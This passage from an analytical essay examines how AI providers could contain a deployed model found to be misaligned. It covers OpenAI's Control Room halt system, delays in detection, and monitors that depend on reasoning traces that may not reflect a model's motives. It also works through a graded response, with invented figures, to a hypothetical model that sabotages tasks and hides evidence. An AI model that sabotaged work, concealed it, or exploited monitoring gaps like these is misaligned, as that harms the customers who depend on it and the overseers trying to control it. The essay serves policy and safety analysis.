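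There is no sign that any customer lost access because of the July break-in. OpenAI's detailed account mentions no such loss, and OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* says the August measures were "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". That wording could still allow for a pause on some products, but their users would probably have said so.

Leaving customers connected may have been right, because the break-in began in a research environment that could be fixed without turning off ChatGPT. The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI will accept large losses of its own to contain a danger, but weak evidence that it would impose losses on customers. Customers can leave, sue or complain to a regulator far more easily than OpenAI's researchers can.

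### Why 35 seconds is the wrong number

In November 2026 OpenAI described a system called Control Room that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds. Simon Willison's first failed request came 69 minutes after Anthropic's public notice in June, but that interval measures something different from OpenAI's figure.

According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system's clock starts with "a decision to intervene", so it leaves out the time taken to notice a problem and decide what to do about it. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system picking up worrying activity. Staff then had another 30 minutes to establish that the alert was false, and were expected to pause the work if they couldn't. If those targets still apply, a bad case could take an hour before the decision and another 35 seconds for the halt itself. The hour starts only once the monitors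 have picked something up. They rely partly on the model's written reasoning, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that this is not always an accurate account of the model's motives.

Control Room also covers research jobs, such as training and evaluation, on OpenAI's own infrastructure. It isn't described as controlling customers' requests, some of which go through other companies' clouds. OpenAI has had practical reasons to keep research jobs and customer requests apart. In July 2025, a faulty code change on a cluster meant mainly for low-priority jobs disrupted ChatGPT search and one API model because the cluster was also managing some customer traffic. OpenAI then added safeguards to keep customer traffic off that cluster.

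The system's design would also be hard to extend to services for customers. If Control Room breaks down, it stops the models. That is sensible for a training run, which can restart the next day, but a payment service built the same way would go down whenever its safety system had a fault, and customers would probably not accept that.

A provider could still cut customers off much faster than in June. It would need a prepared order, someone awake with the authority to give it, and cloud partners that had rehearsed the procedure. No provider has published a timed drill of this kind.

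### A graded response to a misaligned model

Suppose hospitals, banks and software companies have deeply integrated a provider's main model, and the provider discovers that the model sometimes sabotages its tasks and hides the evidence. The provider could restrict what the model can do, move customers to an older one, keep the model running only for critical users, or withdraw it altogether. O'Brien and colleagues recommend having all these options ready. Each option has to pass the threshold test on its own.

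The numbers in this example are invented. The model performs 100 million tasks a day and does something harmful in one of every 100,000, or 1,000 times a day. In 800 of those cases it uses a tool, for instance to change a file or send a payment. In the other 200 it only writes something harmful, such as code with a hidden flaw that a person later installs.

| Measure | Assumption | Harmful actions per day |
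|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1,000 |
| Restrict tools | All tool use stops | 200 |
| Reroute to an older model | It has the same fault at half the rate, with tools on | 500 |
| Exempt critical users | They account for 2 percent of tasks; everyone else loses access | 20 |
| Withdraw | 60 percent of the work moves to a rival with the same fault | 600 |

*Restricting tools* is the quickest measure and keeps part of the service running. The provider can refuse any request that asks the model to use a tool. But a customer's own software often carries out the model's instructions, and some programs read commands from ordinary text, so they would keep carrying out those commands. Other programs would fail silently, like the workflow that kept using last week's data when Kondratiuk changed models. A text-only assistant would also be of little use to a bank that relies on the model to handle its payments.

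*Rerouting to an older model* works well if the fault is new. OpenAI could undo the flattering GPT-4o update because it had a recent version without the problem. A fault from an earlier stage of training may be in both models. In the example, moving everyone to the older model with its tools on would leave more harm than keeping the current model with its tools off. Moving everyone to the older model and turning its tools off would reduce the total to 100. The provider would first have to find out the older model's fault rate, which is difficult if the model behaves well during tests.

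The June case included a mild version of this problem. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8, the fallback for Fable 5, could find the same flaws. That did little harm if the work was as routine as Anthropic said, but if the government had been right that the technique was dangerous, the fallback would have been dangerous too.

*Exempting critical users* has the lowest total in the table, but those 20 harmful actions a day would happen in places like hospitals and power companies, where each could do far more damage than a bad line of code in a game. An approved list made sense for Mythos 5 because the government feared what untrustworthy users might do and could choose trustworthy ones. Vetting a hospital would not stop a model from sabotaging the hospital's work. A safer exemption would last only as long as the hospital needed to switch to its backup. During that time, the model would work without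 tools, and a person would approve anything that affected a patient.

Withdrawing the model stops it from harming this provider's customers, except through code it has already written and changes it has already made. Many of those customers will take their work to a rival. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed incidents in which their models gained access to real organisations during evaluations. These incidents may not share a cause, but they make it risky to assume that a rival's model is free of the fault. If it isn't, the 600 harmful actions a day continue, and customers also face the disruption of moving.

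Someone would then have to act on several providers at once. The providers could tell each other about the fault, but competition law discourages them from agreeing to cut off the same customers. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary could act only against the provider whose model had caused an incident, so the Secretary could not act against a rival until that rival's model had caused one too. The Commission could send requests to several providers, but only for the European market. And if every good model became unavailable at once, customers would have no replacement unless they had a fallback that works without AI. The Defense Department needed months to replace Claude even while Claude was still running.

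Starting with the mildest measure also gives a deceptive model time to act. If staff restrict its tools on Monday and reroute its users on Thursday, the model can still write code for people to install during those three days. When the cause is unknown and the harm could be very large, the provider would do better to first stop everything it can without endangering lives, then restore access in stages as the evidence improves. Access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 also returned in stages, but only after two weeks of negotiation. To do this within hours, a provider would need to know beforehand which customers can't safely stop using the model, and those customers would need to have practised working without it.
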